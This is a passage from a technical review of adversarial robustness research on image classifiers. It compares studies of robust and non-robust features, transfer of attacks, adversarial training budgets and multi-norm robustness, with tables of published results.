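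These conclusions depend on treating agreement between networks as evidence of a real feature. Networks of the same design might share a flaw, which the measure would count as a feature. A single network might also have found a useful pattern that the other four missed, and an attack on it would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues note that the measure may fail where networks trained from different starting weights vary a lot in performance. They also expect bugs and feature-based attacks to lie on a spectrum, so they report shares below several cutoffs (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). At 1/255, the share of bugs for the standard network is 23.1% with a cutoff of 0.01 and 64.3% with a cutoff of 0.1.

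## Experiments that change the task, the data or the way of learning

Most of the experiments with rebuilt training sets tested new classifiers on the same classes and the same kind of pictures the original network had learned from. All the experiments with rebuilt sets used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. But a feature's usefulness depends on the collection of pictures, and later experiments changed the way of learning, the task or the test pictures to see which features remain useful.

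### Learning without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that patterns that look like noise could be useful in the way that ears and wheels are. They built robust and non-robust sets from CIFAR-10 and from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, by imitating the features of supervised networks. They then trained new networks on these sets with four methods:

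- Supervised learning trains a network to predict the labels.
- Contrastive learning crops and recolours each picture in two different ways. It trains a network to give the two versions similar lists of numbers and to give other pictures different lists.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion models learn to restore pictures from noisy copies.

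The last three are self-supervised, meaning they don't use labels. To score them, Li and colleagues froze the trained network, called an encoder, and trained a linear classifier on its output with the labels of the same set. They tested the classifier on ordinary pictures and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches after learning from ordinary pictures. A ratio of 1 means the rebuilt set was as good as the original. A set's overall score is its lowest ratio across the four methods.

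| Training set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

(The published overall scores for Tiny-ImageNet are 0.672 and 0.134, which don't match the lowest of the four published ratios.)

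The robust sets worked fairly well with every method, but the non-robust sets worked well only with supervised learning, where the CIFAR-10 version even beat the robust set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns planted in the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to treat them as a sign of that class.

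The comparison with backdoors goes too far, because non-robust features predict the label in ordinary test pictures, while a planted pattern predicts it only in pictures that someone has tampered with. We know this about non-robust features because a supervised classifier trained on the non-robust set reached 91% of its normal accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

The results don't contradict the 2019 definition of Ilyas and colleagues either. Its formula for usefulness doesn't involve training, so a different training method can't change whether a feature is useful. Li and colleagues define a feature as a filter that turns one picture into another, and measure how well a network does after learning from the filtered pictures. They regard the 2019 definition as the special case of supervised learning, but a feature can predict the label even if a particular method never picks it up. Their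 sense of "useful" is stricter because a feature has to help with all four methods, and it gets a low score if even one doesn't pick it up.

A method with a low score may still have learned something. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a contrastive classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and it was 78.5% accurate. If that accuracy is typical, a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, while guessing would give 10%.

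The way Li and colleagues built the sets also favoured robust features. They put no limit on the changes that created the robust set, but they limited the changes for the non-robust set to an l2 norm of 0.5. Everything else in a non-robust picture comes from the randomly drawn photograph. Since a CIFAR-10 picture is at a distance of about 14 from the average picture, a change of 0.5 accounts for roughly $0.5^2/14^2$, or 0.13%, of the squared distance. A network that fills in missing pixels can barely reduce its error by learning such a faint pattern. Supervised training strongly favours learning it, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label. We would therefore expect masked image modelling to score badly with the non-robust set even if the pattern predicted the class perfectly.

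Another experiment gives better support for the idea that each method has its own non-robust features. Li and colleagues used the three kinds of self-supervised network to build non-robust datasets, starting from random noise, and then trained new networks on these datasets. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Network that supplied the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
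|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set worked best with the method that had supplied its features, although the margin for masked image modelling is tiny. The supervised column is the most informative because a supervised network gains from any pattern that predicts the labels, however faint. Yet the supervised network learned little from the contrastive set, on which contrastive learning reached 60.0%. Starting from noise may have made learning harder, as it did for Ilyas and colleagues, but the result was similar when the contrastive set was made from photographs (22.2% with supervised learning and 41.8% with contrastive learning).

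Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same design. This separation is gradual. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they left out the random cropping and recolouring, and a small extra network that contrastive learning uses only during training, accuracy under attack fell to 59.8%. An attack that pushed the encoder's output away from its original value lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss itself lowered it to 0.8%.

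### Robust sets under stronger attacks

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, to test whether training on robust datasets produces robust networks. The self-supervised encoders had almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, whichever dataset they were trained on.

| Training set | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% |
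| Robust set from a supervised network | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% |
| Robust set from a contrastive network | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% |

The robust sets added about one percentage point at most, and the diffusion model did worse with them than with ordinary pictures. This is unsurprising, because self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so it doesn't favor the features that predict them over other structure in the pictures.

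In the conference version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a supervised classifier trained on a robust set had a robust accuracy of 3.65% at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 0.54% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. A later revision raised these figures to 18.9% and 12.4%. The revised l2 figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with a weaker attack, so most of the moderate robustness they reported seems to be real. The conference version concluded that robust sets can't make a model robust under AutoAttack, but the revision claims only that they can't give "universal" robustness across learning methods.

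Two classifiers can learn from the same "robust features" and differ more than twofold in robust accuracy because of routine training choices. When Li and colleagues trained on the robust set without randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, robust accuracy was 8.2% under l2 attacks and 4.3% under l-infinity attacks. Adding both raised these figures to 19.5% and 12.4%, while accuracy on unattacked pictures rose only from 77.8% to 81.8%.

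### Telling drones from everything else

In one-class classification, a program has to recognise one kind of thing and reject everything else, including things it never saw in training. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) studies small networks that detect drones. The classifiers learned to separate drones from birds and airliners, and were also tested on other objects, such as airships, jeeps and trucks. Each classifier used a fixed encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and only the final part was trained for this task. The three encoders were MobileNetV3-small, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet18, with 3, 5.3 and 11 million weights.

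These classifiers were hard to attack at the usual budgets. An l2 budget of 0.25 had no real effect, and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 had only a mild one. Only an l-infinity budget of 0.25, about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, brought most of them close to random performance. The researchers then gave each image a random label, perturbed it towards that label at budgets of 4/255, 0.25 and 0.5, and trained new classifiers on the results.

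At the two larger budgets, the new classifiers based on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 were almost perfect on attacked test pictures with new labels, while those based on EfficientNetB0 were no better than chance. The researchers conclude that EfficientNetB0 had features that were neither robust nor useful. Neither a network's size nor its resistance to attack predicted its result.

However, a classifier can do well on attacked test pictures just by recognising traces of the attack. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness in terms of ordinary pictures with their true labels. On such pictures, all three kinds of classifier were at chance after training on attacks of size 0.5. Their overall performance improved as the budget shrank but remained far below that of classifiers trained on ordinary pictures.

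The largest budget is also too large to separate one feature from another. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Suppose a feature has the value $c$ on that grey picture. After this attack, its average product with the label is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot c]=c\,\mathbb{E}[y]=0$$

when the two classes are equally common. The worst attack is at least as damaging, so no feature at all can have positive robust usefulness at this budget. Even the outline of a drone counts as non-robust. The results at 4/255 are easier to compare with those for CIFAR-10, and there all three networks gave better than chance performance on the attacked test pictures, although most of their features were still fairly robust at that budget.

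The fixed encoders may explain why some features are useless. ImageNet training favours features that help distinguish a thousand classes, and some of these may be uncorrelated with whether a picture shows a drone. A feature can therefore be useful for ImageNet but useless for drone detection, and an attacker can still exploit it if the drone classifier gives it any weight.

### Medical pictures and damaged pictures

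Results were more consistent for medical images. In the relabelling experiment of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, the new classifiers beat chance in all five collections, which also include ultrasound images and CT scans. Robust features may have leaked into the randomly labelled training sets, but the classifiers lacked robust accuracy, which suggests that they relied mainly on non-robust features.

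The researchers also compared standard training with adversarial training at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They tested both networks on ordinary pictures, on pictures damaged by blur, noise, contrast changes or compression, and under AutoAttack at 4/255. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the classes in two of the collections, PathMNIST (tissue samples) and OctMNIST (retinal scans).

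| Collection | Training | Ordinary pictures | Damaged pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on damaged pictures by 8 to 33 points in every collection except the chest X-rays. When the researchers doubled the budget to 8/255, the adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures. The classifiers trained on attacked pictures improved a little in some collections and got clearly worse in others, but all still beat chance.

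The researchers attribute the standard networks' loss of accuracy on damaged pictures to non-robust features. This is plausible, since blur and noise disturb the fine detail in which such features often lie. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers acknowledge that training on damaged pictures might also narrow the gap. They used low-resolution pictures and artificial damage, and recommend further tests with pictures from independent sources.

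A classifier could fail for a different reason on pictures from another hospital. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier research on pneumonia detectors that relied on markers specific to one hospital and did badly at others. Such a marker may well be robust, but its robustness doesn't protect the classifier where the marker no longer predicts the disease.

### Robust features that stop predicting the label

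Moayeri and colleagues studied whether adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on spurious features. They began with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of inputs. Core features determine the number, apart from some noise, and spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. For Gaussian data, they prove that the average worst-case squared error is

$$c_2\,\sigma^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

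where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. At a budget of zero, this is simply $\sigma^2$, and the best weights ignore the spurious features completely. With a positive budget, it can pay to accept a larger error without an attack in exchange for a smaller dual norm.

A simplified case shows the role of the norm. In the training data, a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature, so a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make the same predictions. If the copy is three times as large as the original, a weight of one third on the copy alone also gives those predictions. The options differ only in their dual norms, which the table lists for each attacker.

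| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | l-infinity attacker | l2 attacker | l1 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (copy of equal size) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.33 (copy three times as large) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the features are equally large, splitting the weight between them helps against an l2 or l1 attacker, who has to divide the budget between the features, but not against an l-infinity attacker. A larger spurious feature helps against all three attackers, because a fixed change is smaller relative to the feature.

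Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. Training under l1 and l2 put more of the weight on the spurious features as the budget grew. Training under l-infinity put weight on them only after the researchers had scaled them up. When the researchers then disrupted the correlation in the test data, models that used all five features were consistently more vulnerable than models restricted to the core features, regardless of which had done better before the change.

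In the simulations, core and spurious features are separate inputs. Photographs may mix them, a limitation that Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on photographs and compared them with standard networks of the same sizes. The 20 networks covered two sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two norms (l2 and l-infinity), with five perturbation budgets for each norm.

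Two of the tests changed the background behind an object:

- ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes. One version of its test pictures places each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and another version uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two shows how much a network relies on the background. It was larger than for the standard networks in nine of the ten l2-trained networks and five of the ten l-infinity-trained ones.
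- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the type of bird. After retraining only the last layer on these pictures, the researchers compared accuracy on matching and non-matching test pictures. The gap was larger than for the standard network of the same size in all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained ones.

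The evidence for l2 training is strong. The ResNet-50 trained at an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when ImageNet-9 backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. For l-infinity training, five or six out of ten is about what we'd expect if there were no consistent effect.

Backgrounds also help explain why adversarially trained networks can do well on one changed test set and badly on another. Moayeri and colleagues divided networks' accuracy on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, by their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The ratio was roughly the same for standard and adversarially trained networks. The same ratio for ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, was lower for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. ObjectNet breaks the usual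 link between object and background, which the damage in ImageNet-C leaves in place. But ObjectNet also changes the camera angle, so background alone may not account for the difference.

The medical results look different. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on damaged medical pictures, even though the types of damage were similar to those in ImageNet-C. The two studies used different pictures, networks and perturbation budgets, so a benefit on one dataset may not carry over to another.

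Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured which caused the larger loss of accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, networks trained with either norm became less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand classes, this happened only with l2 training. They suggest that the scale of the spurious features explains the difference. With a thousand classes, many backgrounds are similar, so a small change may be enough to make one resemble the background of another class. With ten classes, the backgrounds differ more, so an l-infinity attacker would need a larger budget. This explanation agrees with the linear theory, but it is still a conjecture about the photographs.

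## Comparisons of classifiers trained at different budgets and norms

Training the same network design on the same pictures several times, changing only the budget, shows what the budget does. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four designs on ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs at nine l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, and three of those designs at five l-infinity budgets as well. The pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, so the same l2 budget allows a smaller average change to each value than it does on CIFAR-10's smaller pictures. A change of l2 length 3, spread evenly, moves each value by only about two of the 255 steps.

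The ResNet-50 with standard training classified 75.8% of unchanged pictures correctly. Accuracy on these pictures fell to 74.8% with a training budget of 0.1, 73.2% at 0.5, 70.4% at 1, 62.8% at 3 and 56.1% at 5. If the network relied on two groups of features with very different critical budgets, we might expect accuracy to fall, level off and then fall again. The curve has no plateau, but this is weak evidence against two groups because accuracy is averaged over a thousand classes. If the steps came at different budgets for different classes, averaging would smooth them out.

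Salman and colleagues published their networks, and two of the other studies below use them, so the three sets of results are not independent. A peculiarity of one training run could affect all three.

### Images that only one network gets right

The accuracy figures don't show whether a robust network fails on the same images as a standard one. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each of 17 robust networks with a standard network of the same design. For each pair, they sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by whether only the standard network, only the robust one, both or neither classified them correctly. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

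| Training budget of the robust network | Both right | Only standard right | Only robust right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.5 | 68.5% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 19.2% |
| l2, 1 | 66.1% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| l2, 3 | 59.2% | 16.9% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 67.5% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 19.4% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 60.3% | 15.9% | 3.6% | 20.2% |

When the l2 budget rises from 0.5 to 3, the number of images that only the standard network gets right more than doubles, while the number that only the robust network gets right falls by about a fifth. The other designs show the same pattern. For each of the 17 robust networks, between 3.1% and 5.3% of the images are classified correctly by the robust network but not by the standard one.

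Zhang and colleagues call the images that only the robust network classifies correctly the Jammed Set. They think non-robust features mislead the standard network on these images, and that the robust network succeeds because it is less sensitive to those features. They call the images that only the standard network classifies correctly the Spurious Set, although sorting images this way does not test whether a feature would stop predicting the label on other data.

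The sorting applies to images, not features. A network combines many features for every image, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them caused the error. Such errors are also consistent with the definition of a useful non-robust feature, because usefulness is an average. A feature that has the right sign on 95% of images, whether robust or non-robust, pushes the network toward a wrong answer on the other 5%.

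Different random starting weights also explain part of the disagreement, since two standard networks that start from different weights will get some different images wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't compare two standard networks, so we can't tell how much of the 4.3% at an l2 budget of 1 is due to robustness. Salman and colleagues' network for a budget of 0.01 could provide a baseline, because an attacker with that budget can move only about six of the 150,528 colour values by a single step, and the network's accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points of the standard network's.

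The membership of the groups is less stable than their size. Zhang and colleagues measure the overlap between two groups as the number of images in both, divided by the number in at least one. When they changed only the l-infinity budget, from 1/255 to 4/255, the two "only robust" groups overlapped by about 0.40 to 0.47, depending on the design. Groups of equal size with this overlap would share between 57% and 64% of their images. Between designs, where the standard network changes too, the overlap was typically below 0.15. Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.02.

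A tiny crop changes the membership of the "only robust" group about as much as the larger budget does. Zhang and colleagues cut 2% off the edges of every image, resized it and sorted the images again, using the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 1. The new group had an overlap of 0.46 with the old one. In a repeat that tracked individual images, 738 of the 2,140 images left the group and 873 new ones joined. With an 8% crop, the overlap was 0.35, but the group still contained 2,291 images. They found similar turnover after mild blurring and on six other datasets.

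They conclude that small changes to the images redistribute these errors instead of removing them. We would also expect this if many of the images lie close to a boundary between classes, where almost any small change can alter the predicted class. In either case, we learn little about an image from its membership in the group unless it stays there after such changes.

The networks' confidence, the probability they assign to the class they choose, varies more regularly with the budget. On images that only the standard ResNet-50 classified correctly, its average confidence was 0.62 when the robust network was trained with an l2 budget of 0.5, 0.66 with a budget of 1 and 0.73 with a budget of 3. Raising the training budget therefore makes the robust network misclassify images that are easier for the standard one.

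### Removing and transplanting fine detail

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether fine detail misleads the standard network, again using the ResNet-50s with l2 budgets of 0 and 1. A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that repeat a few times across it to fine ones that repeat up to 112 times. A low-pass filter removes the patterns finer than a chosen cutoff.

With a cutoff of 50 repeats, the standard network's accuracy on the "only robust" images rose from 0% to 31.8%, and its accuracy on images that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. A stricter cutoff of 30 reduced its accuracy on the "only standard" images from 100% to 23.7%. Zooming in on the centre of the images also raised accuracy on the "only robust" group and lowered it on the "only standard" group.

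This contrast is partly due to how the groups were chosen. The standard network starts at 0% accuracy on one group and 100% on the other, so changing the images can only raise accuracy on the first and lower it on the second. A fairer test would apply the same filter to images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right. If the network that was wrong then classified about a third of them correctly too, the recovery would have little to do with robustness.

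Zhang and colleagues combined the fine patterns of an "only robust" image with the broad patterns of an image that both networks had classified correctly. If the fine patterns were enough to produce the wrong label, the standard network should often give that label to the combined image. It did so for only 0.17% of random pairs. When the researchers recombined an "only robust" image's own broad and fine patterns, the network repeated its original wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

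Zhang and colleagues interpret this as "spectral-spatial locking", in which fine patterns mislead the network only when they line up with the broad structure of the image they came from. The experiment shows that the fine patterns aren't strong enough to impose a label on an arbitrary picture, but they might still influence the network's scores on other images. For example, a fine detail that tips a picture of one dog breed towards a similar breed may also add a little evidence for the second breed when pasted onto a teapot, though far too little to outweigh the evidence for a teapot. Grafting fine patterns between images of the same class, or measuring how much the score for the wrong label changes, would help distinguish the two explanations.

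### Slightly robust networks

Networks trained at very small budgets are nearly as accurate as standard ones, yet attacks computed on them work much better against other networks than attacks computed on standard ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, 2021) computed targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class, on each of the ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues. They altered 1,000 images within an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and counted how often other networks, all with standard training, also chose the target class.

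| Attacked network | Source trained at budget 0 | at 0.1 | at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first four are convolutional networks, like the source network. ViT and CLIP are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. CLIP also learned from pictures with captions instead of class labels. Attacks from the standard network almost never transferred to either ViT or CLIP.

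A class label depends on only part of what a network computes, so Springer and colleagues also compared the networks' features directly. Using the matching procedure with which Ilyas and colleagues had built their robust set, they altered a picture so that its last-layer values in the source network resembled those of an unrelated target picture. They then gave both pictures to another network and measured the cosine similarity between its last-layer values for the two, which is 1 if the two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high similarity means that altering the picture to change its features in the source network also changes its features in the other network in the intended way.

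| Source budget (l2) | Xception | ResNet-50, second version | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.284 | 0.066 | 0.529 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.348 | 0.087 | 0.541 |
| 0.03 | 0.531 | 0.379 | 0.109 | 0.550 |
| 0.05 | 0.563 | 0.432 | 0.129 | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.497 | 0.195 | 0.585 |
| 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.496 | 0.206 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.510 | 0.206 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.484 | 0.203 | 0.613 |
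| 3 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.120 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.321 | 0.086 | 0.566 |

The values rise and fall gradually. They peak at budgets of about 0.1 to 0.5 for convolutional networks and 0.5 to 1 for transformers. (CLIP's values are best compared with one another, since networks differ in how similar their numbers are for unrelated pictures.)

Springer and colleagues infer that standard networks share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares many with all of them. They suggest that as the budget grows further, a network gradually drops the non-robust features that standard networks use. Attacks on networks trained at a budget of 3 support this, since they kept improving as the source network became more robust.

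The rise at small budgets needs a different explanation, because dropping useful features can't increase what a network has in common with others. A little adversarial training may remove blind spots, which Crawford and colleagues found often take a smaller change to exploit than non-robust features do. As the budget grows, training would then shift gradually from mostly removing blind spots to mostly removing features. Springer and colleagues didn't test this directly.

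The fall at large budgets may have a second cause. A very robust source network is harder to influence, so the attack may not bring that network's last-layer values as close to those of the target. The altered image's last-layer values would then also be further from the target's in any other network, even if the two networks shared the same features.

The budget that counts as "slightly robust" depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Springer and colleagues found that the similarity for most networks peaked at source budgets of only 0.03 to 0.05, and by 0.5 it had usually fallen below its value for a standard source. CIFAR-10 pictures have 49 times fewer colour values than ImageNet pictures, so changing every value by the same amount produces an l2 change seven times smaller. This would account for much of the difference between the two datasets.

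### The budget that transfers best to new tasks

The best budget also depends on what the network will be used for. Salman and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new last layer for each of twelve other image datasets, which tests how useful the network's features are for a different task. The table shows the resulting accuracy for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds.

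| Training budget on ImageNet (l2) | CIFAR-10 | Pets | Pets, shrunk and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.6% | 90.9% | 54.0% |
| 0.01 | 82.1% | 90.9% | 54.1% |
| 0.03 | 82.1% | 91.3% | 58.6% |
| 0.05 | 83.8% | 91.2% | 53.6% |
| 0.1 | 85.4% | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.25 | 89.3% | 90.5% | 67.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.1% | 89.6% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 92.9% | 87.8% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 82.5% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 64.4% |

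On CIFAR-10, the network trained at a budget of 3 is 15 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, even though it is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet. On Pets, budgets up to 0.1 barely change accuracy and larger ones lower it. Across the twelve datasets, the best budget for ResNet-50 ranges from 0 for flowers to 3 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100.

To explain the range, Salman and colleagues imagine a task in which the class depends on a single pixel, which is 0 in one class and $\delta$ in the other. A network trained to ignore changes larger than $\delta$ can't tell the two classes apart, but a standard network may do so perfectly. Tasks that depend on small differences between classes should therefore need small training budgets.

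Image size affects how large these differences are. The researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit the ImageNet networks. Enlarging an image eightfold in each direction turns one pixel into 64, so the l2 distance between two images grows roughly eightfold. Features with small critical budgets at the original size therefore have much larger ones after enlargement.

Salman and colleagues tested this idea by shrinking the pictures in all twelve collections to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarging them again. The best budget for ResNet-50 was then between 1 and 5 in every collection. On Pets it moved from 0.03 to 1 (last column of the table).

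The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. Shrinking a picture also destroys the fine detail that a standard network relies on, and the standard network's accuracy on Pets fell from 90.9% to 54.0%. The robust networks may have done better because they cope better with blurred pictures. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for how fine the differences between classes are.

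They also suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help a network on new tasks, so a larger budget helps by increasing robustness but hurts by lowering ImageNet accuracy. To separate the two effects, they fixed the budget at 3, compared six other network designs, and this time retrained every layer for the new task. Designs with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation between them. The two opposing effects of a larger budget would explain why many of the curves rise and then fall.

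Most of the curves change gradually, but one network's accuracy jumps. WRN-50-4, a version of ResNet-50 that is four times as wide, went from 79.8% on CIFAR-10 after standard training to 89.9% at a budget of 0.01, and from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100. None of the other three networks gained more than 3 points on either dataset. A budget this small is unlikely to have removed a whole class of non-robust features, so a difference between the two training runs is a more likely cause. Training the standard version again would test this.

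Widely spaced budgets can also make a gradual rise in accuracy look like a step, as the l-infinity results show. The ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 78.2% after standard training to 90.6% at 0.5/255, the smallest l-infinity budget tested, and then only to 93.7% at 8/255. But a change of 0.5/255 to every colour value has a Euclidean length of 0.76. The accuracy of the l2 networks rises gradually through the smaller budgets and reaches a similar level at budgets of 0.5 to 1.

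### Resisting several norms at once

Networks trained against different norms can have similar accuracy but use different features. Zhang and colleagues found that an l2 budget of 3 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 divided the images in almost the same way. However, Moayeri and colleagues found that l2 training increased reliance on backgrounds more consistently than l-infinity training. A harder test is whether one network can learn features that resist attacks in both norms.

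Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of attack mutually exclusive if no classifier can do better than guessing on average over both. Their theorem gives a case where l-infinity and l1 attacks are mutually exclusive. In 2019 they tested whether robustness to one of these attacks also rules out robustness to the other on CIFAR-10 photographs. They used an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255, which lets the attacker change pixel values by a total of 2,000 steps of 1/255.

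To train against both attacks, they computed an altered picture for each norm and used whichever gave the higher loss:

$$\max\big\{L(x+\delta_\infty,y;\theta),\;L(x+\delta_1,y;\theta)\big\}$$

A second version used the average of the two losses. Both versions need a fast l1 attack. The usual gradient method is slow in l1 because the steepest step changes only one colour value, so Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack that changes many of the most sensitive values at once.

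| Training | Accuracy under l-infinity attack | Accuracy if the attacker picks the worse norm for each picture | Average over the two norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| l1 only | 53.4% | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, average loss | – | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, higher loss | – | 61.1% | 64.1% |

The network trained only against l1 attacks had 66.2% robust accuracy against them. If the norms did not conflict, a single network could match both specialised networks and reach 66.2% against the worse of the two attacks. The best joint network reached 61.1%, so resisting both norms lowered robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

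Robustness to l1 attacks and robustness to l-infinity attacks are far from mutually exclusive on CIFAR-10 at these budgets. A network trained only against l1 attacks still classified 53.4% of pictures correctly under l-infinity attack, so some of what it learned must withstand both. Training against l-infinity attacks, however, gave little protection against l1 attacks.

For the joint networks, accuracy against the worse attack is only about 3 points below the average accuracy over the two norms. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that the networks classify most pictures correctly under both attacks or under neither. They also found that the joint networks classified every training picture correctly under attack, and suggest that the networks may have memorised pictures because they could not find enough features that are robust under both norms.

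MNIST was harder. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1. Networks trained against a single norm did well against attacks in that norm, but the best network trained against all three classified only about half of the digits correctly when the attacker could choose the norm.

They traced part of the failure to how the networks resist l-infinity attacks. Most pixels in MNIST are black (a value of 0), and the first layer learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. No change within the l-infinity budget can lift a black pixel above that threshold. An l1 or l2 attack can lift a few pixels above it by changing them a lot, but an attack that follows the gradient won't find this change. Below the threshold, brightening a pixel slightly doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero. The network therefore appeared robust to the gradient attacks used in training,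 but attacks that don't use gradients exposed the weakness. A search for the worst change that relies on gradients can likewise overestimate a feature's robustness.

Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker split the budget between two kinds of change to the same picture. The neural networks behaved much as the paper's proofs for linear classifiers suggest. On CIFAR-10, mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered the accuracy of a network trained against both only from 61.1% to 58.0%. For networks trained against l-infinity changes and rotations with shifts, mixing the two lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

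## Measurements inside trained networks

Robust accuracy describes a whole network and doesn't show which of its features fail under attack. Researchers have looked for vulnerability in layers, single units, the fine and broad detail of the input, and the way a layer packs its features together. Most of their methods produce a number on a continuous scale, so dividing the results into two classes requires choosing a threshold.

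### How far an attacker can move a layer

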